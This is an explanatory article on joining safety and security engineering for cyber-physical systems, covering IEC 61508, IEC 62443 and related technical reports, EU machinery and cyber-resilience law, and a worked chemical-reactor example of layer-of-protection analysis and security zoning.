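# Safety–security co-engineering standards for cyber-physical systems

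## What safety engineers and security engineers each try to prevent

Safety–security co-engineering means doing safety analysis and security analysis together, or at least with planned exchanges between the two teams, when designing cyber-physical systems that can hurt people. In a cyber-physical system, software controls something physical, such as a chemical plant, a railway's signals or a car. Safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent injuries caused by worn parts and design mistakes, while security engineers have tried to prevent those caused by tampering. The two professions developed with separate regulations, standards and habits, and since about 2010 standards bodies and researchers have been trying to join them.

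Separating safety from security was tolerable while safety equipment ran on custom-built electronics with no outside connections. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue in *Security-Informed Safety* that safety systems now contain commercial hardware and software and exchange data over standard network protocols, and that the "air gap" supposed to isolate them from other networks is often a myth.

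### The basic terms, on one machine

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems built from electronics and software. To explain it to newcomers, IEC (2004) used the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When the operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock switch cuts power to the motor and applies a brake.

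A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, here the blade turning while the cover is open. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the risk is higher if the blade could cut off a hand than if it would only bruise it, and higher if operators lift the cover many times a day than once a month. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the definitions volume of IEC 61508, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". A safe machine can therefore still injure someone, and how much risk is tolerable depends on the values of the society that uses it.

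A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. IEC's engineers wrote one for the blade: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Those figures come from the hazard analysis. A separate risk assessment determines the safety integrity, which is how likely the function is to work when needed. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the blade's function gets SIL 2. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours, or about every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running.

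Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It includes a sensor that switches off an overheating motor but not heat-resistant insulation, even though both guard against the same hazard. IEC's brochure *Functional safety* (2015) gives the more familiar examples of a car window that stops when it meets a child's fingers and a lawnmower that shuts off when it tips over.

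To illustrate the security terms, suppose the manufacturer replaces the interlock's simple circuit with a programmable controller and connects it to the factory network so that technicians can service it remotely. The controller accepts a new program from any computer on the network without requiring a password, which is a vulnerability. A threat is a possible deliberate action that could cause harm by exploiting a vulnerability, such as loading a program that treats the cover as shut whatever the switch reports. Loading that program would be an attack. The hazard is still a blade turning under an open cover. Bloomfield and colleagues make the general point that a safety system's hazards stay the same, but the judgement of how likely they are to lead to an accident may have to change.

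### Wear, design errors and deliberate acts

The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on health and safety at work, defines random hardware failures as those that result from physical faults such as wear and tear and occur randomly in time. For example, a contact in the blade's interlock may weld itself shut. Nobody can predict when a given switch will do this, but a maker can estimate the failure rate by observing many switches. If 1,000 switches run for 10,000 hours each and five fail dangerously, the rate is five failures in ten million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is half the maximum rate SIL 2 allows for the whole safety function, which also depends on the circuit, the motor and the brake.

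Systematic faults are errors, typically in specification or design, that stay hidden until a combination of inputs or a condition in the surroundings triggers them. Suppose the designers tested the brake with a light blade, and a customer's heavier one takes a second and a half to stop. Every machine with that blade will break the one-second rule every time, and a new brake of the same type would not fix it. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the functional-safety consultancy exida, the committee that wrote the definitions decided to count random failures in the calculated failure rate and leave out systematic ones, reasoning that a change could fix a systematic fault permanently.

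In the 2010 text of its standard, IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows a manufacturer to treat the target failure figure as achieved once the manufacturer has met all the standard's requirements. A claim of "less than one dangerous failure in a million hours" therefore rests on counted failures for the hardware and, for the design, on a convention that accepts good engineering practice in place of measurement.

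Software makes this harder, because IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. Some engineers conclude that statistics has no place in judging software. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the statistics of software failure, contains a rebuttal. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but that input may turn up at random, and then the failures turn up at random too. Take a programming error that makes the blade's controller miss the switch only if the cover opens during a brief self-test. If this happens on one lift in 100,000 and operators lift the cover ten times an hour, the failure rate is

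10 lifts per hour × 1/100,000 = 10⁻⁴ per hour,

a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 2. The calculation treats the failures as a Poisson process, a model in which events arrive at a constant average rate and each is independent of what went before.

So a failure rate can describe a design error, as long as people keep using the machine as they did when the rate was measured. An intruder who knows about the error and can reach the controller will start the self-test whenever the cover opens, and the one chance in 100,000 becomes a near certainty. The intruder has changed the pattern of use on which the rate was based, even though the program and its fault are the same. An analyst also cannot calculate a rate of attack by dividing the number of past attacks by hours, as with failures of worn switches, because that number depends on who had a reason to attack and what defences they met.

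### The benevolent threat model

Older safety analysis took for granted what Bloomfield and colleagues call a "benevolent threat model", in which no one is trying to hurt anyone. The causes of harm that safety engineers consider include human error, power loss and what IEC calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as an operator taping down the interlock switch to get the cleaning done faster.

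A worn contact is as likely to fail during an empty night shift as when someone's hand is near the blade. Some failures will therefore harm nobody, and an analyst may lower the risk estimate to reflect this. An attacker, however, can wait until someone is in danger, such as when the cleaning crew is at the machine.

An attacker can also deliberately cause failures that would rarely coincide by chance. Suppose the machine has two interlock switches and each fails to respond on one lift in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both will fail together on one lift in a million, which is why engineers like to duplicate components. Damp or a bad batch of parts can still disable both switches at once, and IEC lists such common-cause failures among the problems to control. An attacker who reprograms the controller to ignore both switches defeats them with a single change. Bloomfield and colleagues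 warn that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers for reasons like this.

Attackers have deliberately combined failures. On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected 30 substations in Ukraine and cut power to 80,000 customers. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, describe a well-coordinated operation that combined malware on workstations and servers, direct intervention by the attackers, and a denial-of-service attack on the phone systems. An analyst who had treated the loss of the substations and the loss of the phones as independent events would have thought it extremely unlikely that both would happen at once.

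Attackers adapt to defences. A stronger brake permanently reduces the old wear problem, but if the manufacturer puts a password on the controller, an intruder may steal the password or look for another way in. Attackers also get better tools over the years, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that this weakening of defences may have a major effect on how long a company can keep its installed equipment. The Poisson model fails here because each attempt depends on what the attacker learned from the one before.

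In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) writes that reliable software has to run on "Murphy's computer", where errors occur at random, whereas secure software has to run on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary repeatedly makes things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". Anderson coined the phrase "Satan's computer" in a paper with Roger Needham.

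IEC (2004) stated that IEC 61508 did not cover precautions against unauthorised persons damaging the safety that the equipment had achieved. Bloomfield and colleagues (2013) quoted a later requirement for analysts to consider "malevolent and unauthorized actions" during hazard and risk analysis, but thought that the standards still needed to be designed more explicitly for this purpose. In process plants, a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, controller and valves, carries out the safety functions. StJohn-Green (2019), in *If it is not secure, it is not safe*, takes the first reported cyber-attack on an SIS as proof that, without security measures, an attacker can invalidate the argument that a plant is safe.

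### Two ways to draw the line

Bloomfield and colleagues describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as the reverse. On the blade machine, safety engineers protect the operator's hand and security engineers protect the controller. Trail of Bits draws the same distinction for machine-learning models in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*. It concludes that safety methods may be better than threat modelling for addressing harms a model causes, because threat modelling aims to protect the system itself.

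IEC lists electromagnetic interference among the causes of dangerous failure that safety engineers have to control, even though this distinction would make it a security problem, since it comes from the environment and disturbs the system.

Other authors distinguish safety from security by the intent of whoever caused the loss. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional system failures to safety and intentional adversarial actions to security. Jore (2019), in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety*, finds that academic definitions often rely on this distinction, but objects that intentionality also plays a part in safety. The operator with the tape, for example, disables the interlock on purpose but doesn't want anyone hurt, so malice would be a better test than intent.

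If safety and security differ only in whether harm is intended, engineers can do much of the analysis without considering intent. Investigators may never learn whether a loss was accidental, and the injury is the same either way. Engineers can start with the losses they must prevent and the design weaknesses that would permit them, since they can act on both, and list possible attackers later. STPA-Sec, a method for analysing control loops, follows this order.

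That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it is less help in choosing a defence, because the right protection depends on whether there is an adversary. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, will reveal that electrical noise has corrupted a command to the brake, but an intruder can change the command and compute a new checksum to match.

The two definitions also disagree about the case that matters most here, an intruder whose program injures the operator. The definition based on direction puts this case in both fields, because security engineers failed to protect the controller and safety engineers failed to stop the machine from harming a person. The definition based on intent puts it in security alone. A safety team could then leave it out of the hazard analysis because it is deliberate, while a security team used to protecting data might never learn that the blade must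 stop within one second. Direction therefore seems the better basis for dividing responsibility.

Engineers from different industries may define "safety" and "security" differently without noticing. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions of the two terms used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Netkachova and Bloomfield write that safety and security engineers can also use the same term for different concepts.

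### What a standard is and what a certificate shows

A standard is a document that sets out requirements specialists have agreed on for a product or a way of working. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other fields. ISO and SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, jointly wrote ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for security in cars.

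IEC's members are national committees. Technical committees draft the texts, any interested member may take part, and the members vote on the result. IEC describes its publications as recommendations that express, as nearly as possible, an international consensus. They bind a company when a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires compliance. Revision is slow. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the third is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

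Independent bodies, not the IEC, examine products against the standard and issue certificates. A SIL 2 certificate for the blade's interlock would show that an examiner found the hardware failure figures within the limit and the prescribed methods for avoiding and controlling design errors in use. The interlock may still contain design errors. If the certificate covers only the switch, it also does not establish that the machine is safe, because the safety function depends on every part from the switch to the brake and on where the machine is installed.

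A SIL certificate provides very little information about protection against attackers. IEC's draft of the third edition still sets no requirements of its own for malevolent action beyond the hazard and risk analysis, and refers engineers to separate security standards for the rest.

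## Choosing the standards and dividing the work between them

An engineer who designs protection for a chemical plant or a factory machine works mainly with two families of standards, IEC 61508 for functional safety and IEC 62443 for the security of industrial control systems. Car makers use ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, and many countries also require them to comply with UN Regulation 155 on vehicle security. Each IEC family has its own stages, vocabulary and scale, so the engineer has to decide which team does what and when the teams exchange results.

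### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 has seven parts. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 covers hardware, Part 3 covers software and Part 4 defines the terms. Parts 5 to 7 are guidance, with example methods for choosing a SIL, advice on applying Parts 2 and 3, and an overview of techniques.

Part 1 arranges the work as a safety lifecycle. Engineers define the equipment and its surroundings, analyse the hazards, specify the safety functions and allocate each function to a system. They then build, install and validate those systems, and keep applying the standard through operation, maintenance, modification and scrapping. IEC doesn't prescribe a SIL for any particular machine, so engineers have to derive one from their own risk analysis.

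Operators use the blade's interlock many times a day, so its SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A chemical plant may need its emergency shutdown only once in several years, so the SIL for that function limits the probability that it fails when needed. For such rarely used functions, SIL 2 means between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100. IEC accepts no target for a single system stricter than one failure in 100,000 demands, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours, because it judges that fairly complex systems cannot currently do better.

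The IEC wrote IEC 61508 partly as a template for committees that write standards for particular industries. Process plants follow IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems, and machine builders can follow IEC 62061. Engineers use IEC 61508 directly where no industry standard exists, or when they make a part, such as a safety controller, for several industries.

### What IEC 62443 requires

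IEC publishes the IEC 62443 series jointly with the International Society of Automation (ISA). The series assigns duties by role, so a plant owner and a controller manufacturer read different parts.

| Part | Main users | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-1 | Everyone | Terms, concepts and models |
| 2-1 | Plant owners | Running a security programme |
| 2-3 | Plant owners and product makers | Managing software patches |
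| 2-4 | Integrators and maintenance contractors | Security of the services they provide |
| 3-2 | Plant owners and integrators | Risk assessment, and division into zones and conduits |
| 3-3 | Integrators | Technical requirements for a whole system |
| 4-1 | Product makers | Secure development process |
| 4-2 | Product makers | Technical requirements for components |

ISA revised Part 2-1 in 2024. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Update to ISA/IEC 62443 standards addresses cybersecurity in industrial and critical infrastructure*, the new version groups the requirements into "security program elements" and adds a maturity model for evaluating them.

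A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a communication path between zones. *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (Hunter, 2019) applies these concepts to a railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into each other's path. The interlocking has its own zone, and a one-way switch on the conduit to the monitoring systems lets data out but no commands in.

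For each zone, the team picks a security level (SL), which describes the attacker the zone must withstand. SL 1 covers casual or accidental breaches. SL 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial control. SL 4 covers attackers who also have large resources and strong motivation.

A zone can have a different level for each of the seven "foundational requirements": identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. Taking them in that order, a team might set the target for the blade machine's controller at

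SL-T = (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3).

Confidentiality gets only a 1 because an outsider gains little from knowing that the cover is open, whereas someone could lose a hand if an attacker forged a "cover shut" message. The T stands for target. A component also has a capability level, which is what it can withstand when technicians configure it properly, and the installed zone has an achieved level. If everyone at the factory knows the password to a controller with capability level 3, its zone will achieve a lower level.

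No formula converts a SIL into an SL, although both scales run from 1 to 4, because SIL 3 is a band of failure probabilities and SL 3 is a description of an attacker. In Hunter's view, nobody can assure the effectiveness of security to the same certainty as the integrity of the safety function behind it.

### Deliberate acts in the three editions of IEC 61508

Under the first edition, dated December 1998, analysts had to consider faults and foreseeable misuse, but not attacks.

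Clause 7.4.2.3 of the second edition (IEC, 2010) introduced the duty to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. If analysts find a security threat reasonably foreseeable, they "should" carry out a security threat analysis, and a later clause adds that they "should" use a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. In an IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a manufacturer must consider attackers but can comply without doing either analysis.

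The third edition of IEC 61508 has taken years. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) announced the draft for comment in October 2022 and predicted that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". A revised draft went to a vote between February and May 2025. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC had not published it by mid-November.

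The new edition changes little on security. The binding requirements on malevolent action are still in Clause 7.4.2.3, and IEC leaves the running of security policies out of scope. Notes refer readers to IEC 62443 for security requirements and to the report IEC TR 63069 for guidance on coordination. The 2025 draft also called it "essential" to take protective measures in every relevant phase once an assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk, but IEC's summary of the final text omits that sentence.

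Keeping the security requirements outside IEC 61508 is reasonable, because security rules revised as slowly as that standard would be out of date most of the time. But the handover to security engineers is weak, because notes in IEC standards are not binding. A safety team can record that an intruder might reprogram the interlock and still comply with IEC 61508 even if nobody passes the finding to a security engineer.

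The process industry closed much of this gap in 2016, when clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511 made a security risk assessment of the SIS mandatory. According to Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, the clause extends risk assessment to deliberate attacks and requires the team to describe six things: the devices, the threats to them, the possible consequences and their likelihood, the lifecycle phases considered, any further risk reduction needed, and the measures taken. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process plants, has given plants in Germany more detailed guidance since 2017. The second edition of its guide, presented in *NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised* (2024), also covers plants that use one controller or one programming computer for both ordinary automation and safety.

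### Documents that connect the two families

IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (May 2019), gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements of its own. In the introduction, the IEC committee asks whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". Much of the report compares terms that the two series define differently. It then gives three guiding principles and recommendations for each stage of the lifecycle.

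Under the first principle, security countermeasures should protect the safety functions, and safety engineers should then evaluate those functions on "the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". Under the second, safety engineers should not weaken security, for instance by leaving an emergency password that an intruder could use. Under the third, security engineers should not disable safety, for instance by letting an expired certificate lock operators out of the interlocking.

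Peter Ladkin, a systems-safety researcher, accepted asking for effective countermeasures but objected strongly to assuming them when evaluating safety. Hunter, a member of the working group behind the report, conceded that the committee could have phrased the sentence better. He defended the assumption because nobody can predict how often intruders will succeed against a system whose vulnerabilities are partly unknown. A safety engineer who refused to make it would have to set the probability of failure to 1 and rely on something else. David Mentré, another participant in the exchange, asked how anyone could build a safe networked interlocking without the assumption, since an intruder could overwrite the software and make the device do anything.

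A small calculation shows how much rests on the assumption. Suppose a shutdown function fails by accident on 5 demands in 1,000, comfortably within SIL 2. Suppose also that there is one chance in 100 that an intruder has already disabled it when the demand comes. The probability of failure is then

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 ≈ 0.015,

which is only SIL 1. The 1 in 100 is invented, and Hunter is right that engineers usually cannot measure it. But that is a reason to write the assumption down, name someone responsible for it and review it when the threats change. Safety engineers need some assumption of this kind to do their calculations at all, and it becomes dangerous when readers of the SIL figure don't know about it.

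Ladkin developed the criticism in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020). He argued that the technical report's concept of a "security environment", the protected surroundings in which the safety system is supposed to sit, is too strong, and that the accompanying type of security-risk analysis is incomplete.

IEC followed the report with PAS 63325, a short specification for the whole lifecycle. *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) sets requirements for coordinating the existing lifecycles rather than adding a new one. The requirements include common management of changes and a step for resolving conflicts. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs only a simple majority to pass and can last at most four years. IEC published this one in December 2020 and withdrew it at the start of January 2025.

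IEC is now merging the report and the withdrawn specification into a technical specification, IEC TS 63069. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a training module for plant engineers based on a committee draft, describes heavy revisions to align the text with ISA's guidance for process plants. The draft defines a conflict as the system missing its required performance because people have not coordinated the safety and security measures. The German standards body DIN began its matching project in April 2025, and DIN's *Framework for safety and security* describes plans for requirements as well as recommendations. Until the new document appears, TR 63069 is the one to use. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, confirmed its own edition in February 2026, according to the record of CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020).

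ISA-TR84.00.09 gives engineers in process plants more detailed instructions. In August 2024, ISA replaced the 2017 edition with Part 1 of a new one, and it is still writing Part 2. *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (Bassett, 2025) summarises the approach. The team follows the IEC 61511 safety lifecycle and applies parts of IEC 62443 at each phase. For example, it uses Part 3-2 during hazard and risk assessment, and Part 2-3 when modifying or decommissioning the system.

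For machinery, IEC 62061 leaves specific security measures to IEC 63074. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the edition that upgraded IEC 63074 from a report to a technical specification, sets out how weaknesses in each of the seven foundational requirements could affect a safety-related control system. A new chapter covers protecting machines against corruption of their software and data, with advice on remote access, wireless links and portable devices.

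The specification covers intentional malicious actions but excludes hardware tampering, such as rewiring or swapping components, and physical bypassing of the safety controls. On the blade machine, it would cover an intruder who plugs a laptop into the controller but not one who opens the cabinet and bridges the interlock's terminals with wire. It also excludes an operator taping down the switch, though the safety team should already have dealt with that as foreseeable misuse. Malicious rewiring is easier to miss because safety engineers may regard it as a security matter, while security engineers may find it excluded from their document. The machine builder should make a named person responsible for it, and a locked cabinet with a tamper switch may be enough.

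### Three ways to organise the work

A company can keep the two analyses separate, with a defined interface between them. The safety team assumes a protected environment, and the security team has to provide it. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for industrial communication, takes this approach in a safety specification. The document contains no security requirements, and whoever builds the final application must carry out a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443. Separating the analyses suits suppliers, who can certify a safety component without knowing which network it will be used on. It also lets security engineers respond to a new vulnerability without reopening the whole safety analysis.

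*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) describes a more careful version of this arrangement, in which the two disciplines work independently but explicitly model how their requirements relate. The case study links software-design requirements from IEC 61508 to functional requirements from Common Criteria, a widely used security standard. It does this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each item's probability depends on the items connected to it.

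Full separation leaves nobody responsible for noticing contradictory requirements. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, imagines an airport terminal. The availability engineer wants it open around the clock so that people can always reach the vending machines, while the security engineer wants it open only when guards are on duty. Each requirement is sensible and both engineers can complete their analyses, but the terminal cannot meet both requirements.

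Parallel lifecycles deal with this by fixing points at which the teams must exchange results. Bassett recommends pairing a cybersecurity assessment with a functional safety assessment at five points:

- after the risk assessment and the choice of countermeasures
- after detailed design
- after installation, before start-up
- after some operating experience
- after modifications and before decommissioning

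On the blade machine, the safety team would give the security team the one-second stopping limit at the first exchange. A security engineer could then reject an authentication method that delays the stop command by half a second. After detailed design, the security team would give the safety team a list of the network connections that reach both the motor's controller and the interlock, since an intruder on such a connection could defeat both. Each team keeps the methods it knows, and assessors can still check the work against the standard they are qualified in.

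A timetable does not fit attackers very well, though, because someone may publish a vulnerability the week after an exchange, when the next exchange is a year away. PERA's module points out that engineers can validate a safety design and freeze it, whereas security may deteriorate unless someone patches the system. Companies should therefore also hold an exchange whenever a serious vulnerability appears or the network changes. IEC TS 63074 has an annex on events that should trigger a new security risk assessment.

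In a unified analysis, one team works from a single list of losses to prevent and considers both accidental and deliberate causes. This gives the best chance of finding problems that involve both safety and security. Bassett notes that an attack can cause several hazards at once, with consequences that a traditional hazard analysis may not identify. But a unified analysis needs people competent in both fields, and each new threat can force the team to revisit all of it. Safety and security also rest on different kinds of evidence, since the team can count failed switches but has to judge what an attacker might try. Hunter wrote that integrating the two kinds of risk management would be good but is not practical, and that the working group therefore recommended interaction between them instead.

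The standards bodies have mostly chosen parallel lifecycles with exchanges. TR 63069, the withdrawn PAS and ISA's report all take this form, although Bassett calls ISA's version a "unified lifecycle". IEC 61508 by itself is closer to separate analyses with an interface. For most plants parallel lifecycles are the better choice, because they require someone to compare the two sets of requirements without requiring every engineer to master both fields. A small company building one machine may find it simpler to have its three or four engineers do a single analysis together, and the standards don't forbid this.

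### What European law adds

Two EU laws turn part of this guidance into legal duties. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazardous situation. The 2006 directive referred only to operating stresses and external influences. The regulation also requires manufacturers to make uploaded versions of safety software traceable for five years after each upload.

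Section 1.1.9, on corruption, requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends, protect them against accidental or intentional corruption, and design the machine to collect evidence of interventions in its software. The section also covers hardware that carries signals for connecting to that software. The law therefore covers the replacement of a network module with a tampered-with one, but IEC TS 63074 does not, so a manufacturer who follows only the specification could miss a legal duty.

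Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to most products with software or electronics that can connect to a device or network, including safety controllers and connected machines. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration, and protect them against unauthorised access. They must also handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. An update to a safety controller changes validated software, so the safety team has to check the update before anyone installs it on a running machine.

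Most of the act's duties begin on 11 December 2027. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and they also cover products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A unit of the blade machine first sold in March 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation but not the act's design requirements. An identical unit first sold in January 2028 must meet both.

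## Assessing hazards and attacks together in an industrial plant

The committee drafting IEC TS 63069 has developed a sequence for process plants that alternates safety and security steps. In PERA's account, engineers define the project's scope, analyse the hazards and allocate safety functions to layers of protection. They then make a first assessment of cyber risk, divide the equipment into zones and conduits, and write the first safety requirements. Finally, they assess cyber risk in detail and produce a merged set of requirements. Control, functional safety and cybersecurity engineers take part, along with people who know the process and its operation. They do this work late in preliminary engineering, before the company freezes its cost and time estimates, because moving a controller to another network at that stage requires only a change to a drawing.

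This section uses a chemical reactor with invented figures as its example. A controller regulates the feed and the cooling water. If the pressure rises, an alarm prompts an operator to cut the feed by hand. If it rises further, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the vessel. The engineers want to know how dependable an automatic shutdown would have to be and how well they must protect it from intruders.

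### Scope and hazards

The company supplies the functional requirements and its existing policies. The engineers use these to write a scope document, make a first inventory of equipment, list the safeguards already planned, and decide who is responsible for the office computers and who is responsible for the plant's. Both teams then work from the same inventory.

The boundary should be wide. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) recommends including everything from the sensors and valves up to the buffer network between plant and office, plus any cloud service that performs a plant function. For the reactor, this includes the historian, a server that records plant data. A safety engineer working alone would probably leave it out because no safety function depends on it, but an intruder can use it to reach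 other systems.

The safety team leads the hazard analysis. Process plants commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team goes through the process section by section and asks what would happen with more pressure, less flow or no cooling. For example, a controller failure could leave the feed valve open and raise the pressure in the reactor, and in the worst case the vessel ruptures and kills someone. The safety team then gives the security team a list of the hazardous events and the safeguards against each.

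In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) recommend that security engineers take part in the HAZOP itself. They argue that checking whether an attack could start any of the events in a finished hazard report is not enough, because an attacker may be able to cause events that the analysts left out as not credible. Suppose the designers sized the relief valve for a feed valve stuck open. If the cooling also stopped, the pressure might rise faster than the relief valve could vent it. A safety team might reasonably ignore that combination as too unlikely, but an intruder in the controller could open the feed valve and stop the cooling at the same time. The security team should therefore give the safety team a list of the equipment that one intruder could operate together.

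### Allocating the safety functions

The safety team next decides which layers of protection will deal with each hazard. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a simple way to work out how much risk the existing layers leave. The team estimates how often a cause occurs and multiplies that by the probability that each layer fails when needed.

In the example, the controller fails in a way that raises the pressure 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of a rupture is then

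0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. The company tolerates 5 in 10 million a year, which is once in 2 million years. The shutdown has to make up the difference, so the highest acceptable probability that it fails on demand is

(5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ (1 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻³,

or 5 failures in 1,000 demands. Engineers also express this as a risk reduction factor, which the U.S. Department of Energy defines as the inverse of the probability of failure on demand. Here it is 200. The SIL bands for a function that the plant seldom needs are as follows.

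| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Expected interval between ruptures of the example reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 100,000 to 1 million years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 million years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 to 100 million years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion years |

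The reactor needs a SIL 2 shutdown, but SIL 2 covers a range of failure probabilities, some of them too high for this reactor. A shutdown that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands is also SIL 2, but the expected rupture rate would then be 9 in 10 million a year, nearly twice what the company tolerates. The safety team should specify the maximum allowed probability of failure on demand as well as the level.

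The inputs are rough estimates. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, uses 1 in 100 as a screening value for a relief valve's chance of failure, but it reports values from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 in the literature and industry data and warns that a valve's effectiveness depends on the service it is in. If residue from the reaction clogged this plant's valve so that it failed 1 time in 10, the shutdown would have to fail no more than 5 times in 10,000, which is SIL 3.

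The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the original cause. If the alarm comes from the same controller whose failure raised the pressure, the fault may silence the alarm too, and the team has to change the alarm's failure probability from 0.1 to 1. The rupture rate before counting the shutdown then rises to 1 in 1,000 a year, and the shutdown again has to be SIL 3. A careful team would give the alarm its own sensor and electronics, or leave it out of the calculation.

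At the end of this step, the safety team adds the shutdown's sensor, controller and valve to the shared inventory and marks where they connect to the network. The security team needs this information for its own assessment. However, the committee's order means that the safety team has multiplied the layers' probabilities together before anyone has checked whether one intruder could reach several of them. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) describes a reactor testbed in which protection against several hazards relies mainly on the control and safety systems, both of which an attack could compromise. SIL 2 is therefore provisional until the security team has examined the connections.

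### From the worst case to zones

The security team leads the first assessment of cyber risk. It takes the safety team's worst-case consequences and assumes that an attack succeeds, setting its likelihood to 1. For each group of equipment, the team considers what could happen if an attacker controlled it. An intruder in the reactor's controller could raise the pressure, and one in the safety controller could disable the shutdown. Either can lead to a death, which is in the top category of the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's example severity scale. The alliance measures consequences the same way whether an attack or an accident caused them, so the two teams can compare their results.

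Setting the likelihood to 1 means the team does not have to guess about attackers while the design is still sketchy, but it also means the first assessment screens out few systems. If the risk is tolerable, the team can skip the detailed assessment and go straight to writing requirements. The alliance considers this unlikely unless the consequences are so slight that the plant would not need a safety system. A reactor with a SIL 2 shutdown will almost always need the detailed assessment.

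The safety team gets back a worst-case risk for each group of equipment, and sometimes a first security target. With these, the engineers draw the zones and conduits. IEC (2020) includes separating safety-related assets among the requirements of IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the series on risk assessment. If engineers cannot separate them, they should treat the whole zone as safety-related. Devices that technicians connect only temporarily, such as maintenance laptops, also get their own zones. For the reactor, the result might be:

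| Zone | Equipment | Target level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer | Historian, server for software updates | SL 2 |
| Control | Reactor controller, operators' screens, control engineers' workstation | SL 2 |
| Safety | Safety controller, its pressure sensor and shutdown valve, safety engineers' workstation | SL 3 |
| Maintenance | Laptop for servicing the safety controller | SL 3 |

The relief valve is not in any zone. It has a spring and no electronics, so a network message cannot hold it shut.

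At SL 2, the control zone should withstand an attacker such as a dismissed contractor with an old password and tools from the internet. The team chose SL 3 for the safety zone because it judged that a skilled criminal might threaten the plant for money. It saw little reason for a state to attack, so it did not choose SL 4, though another team could reasonably assess these threats differently.

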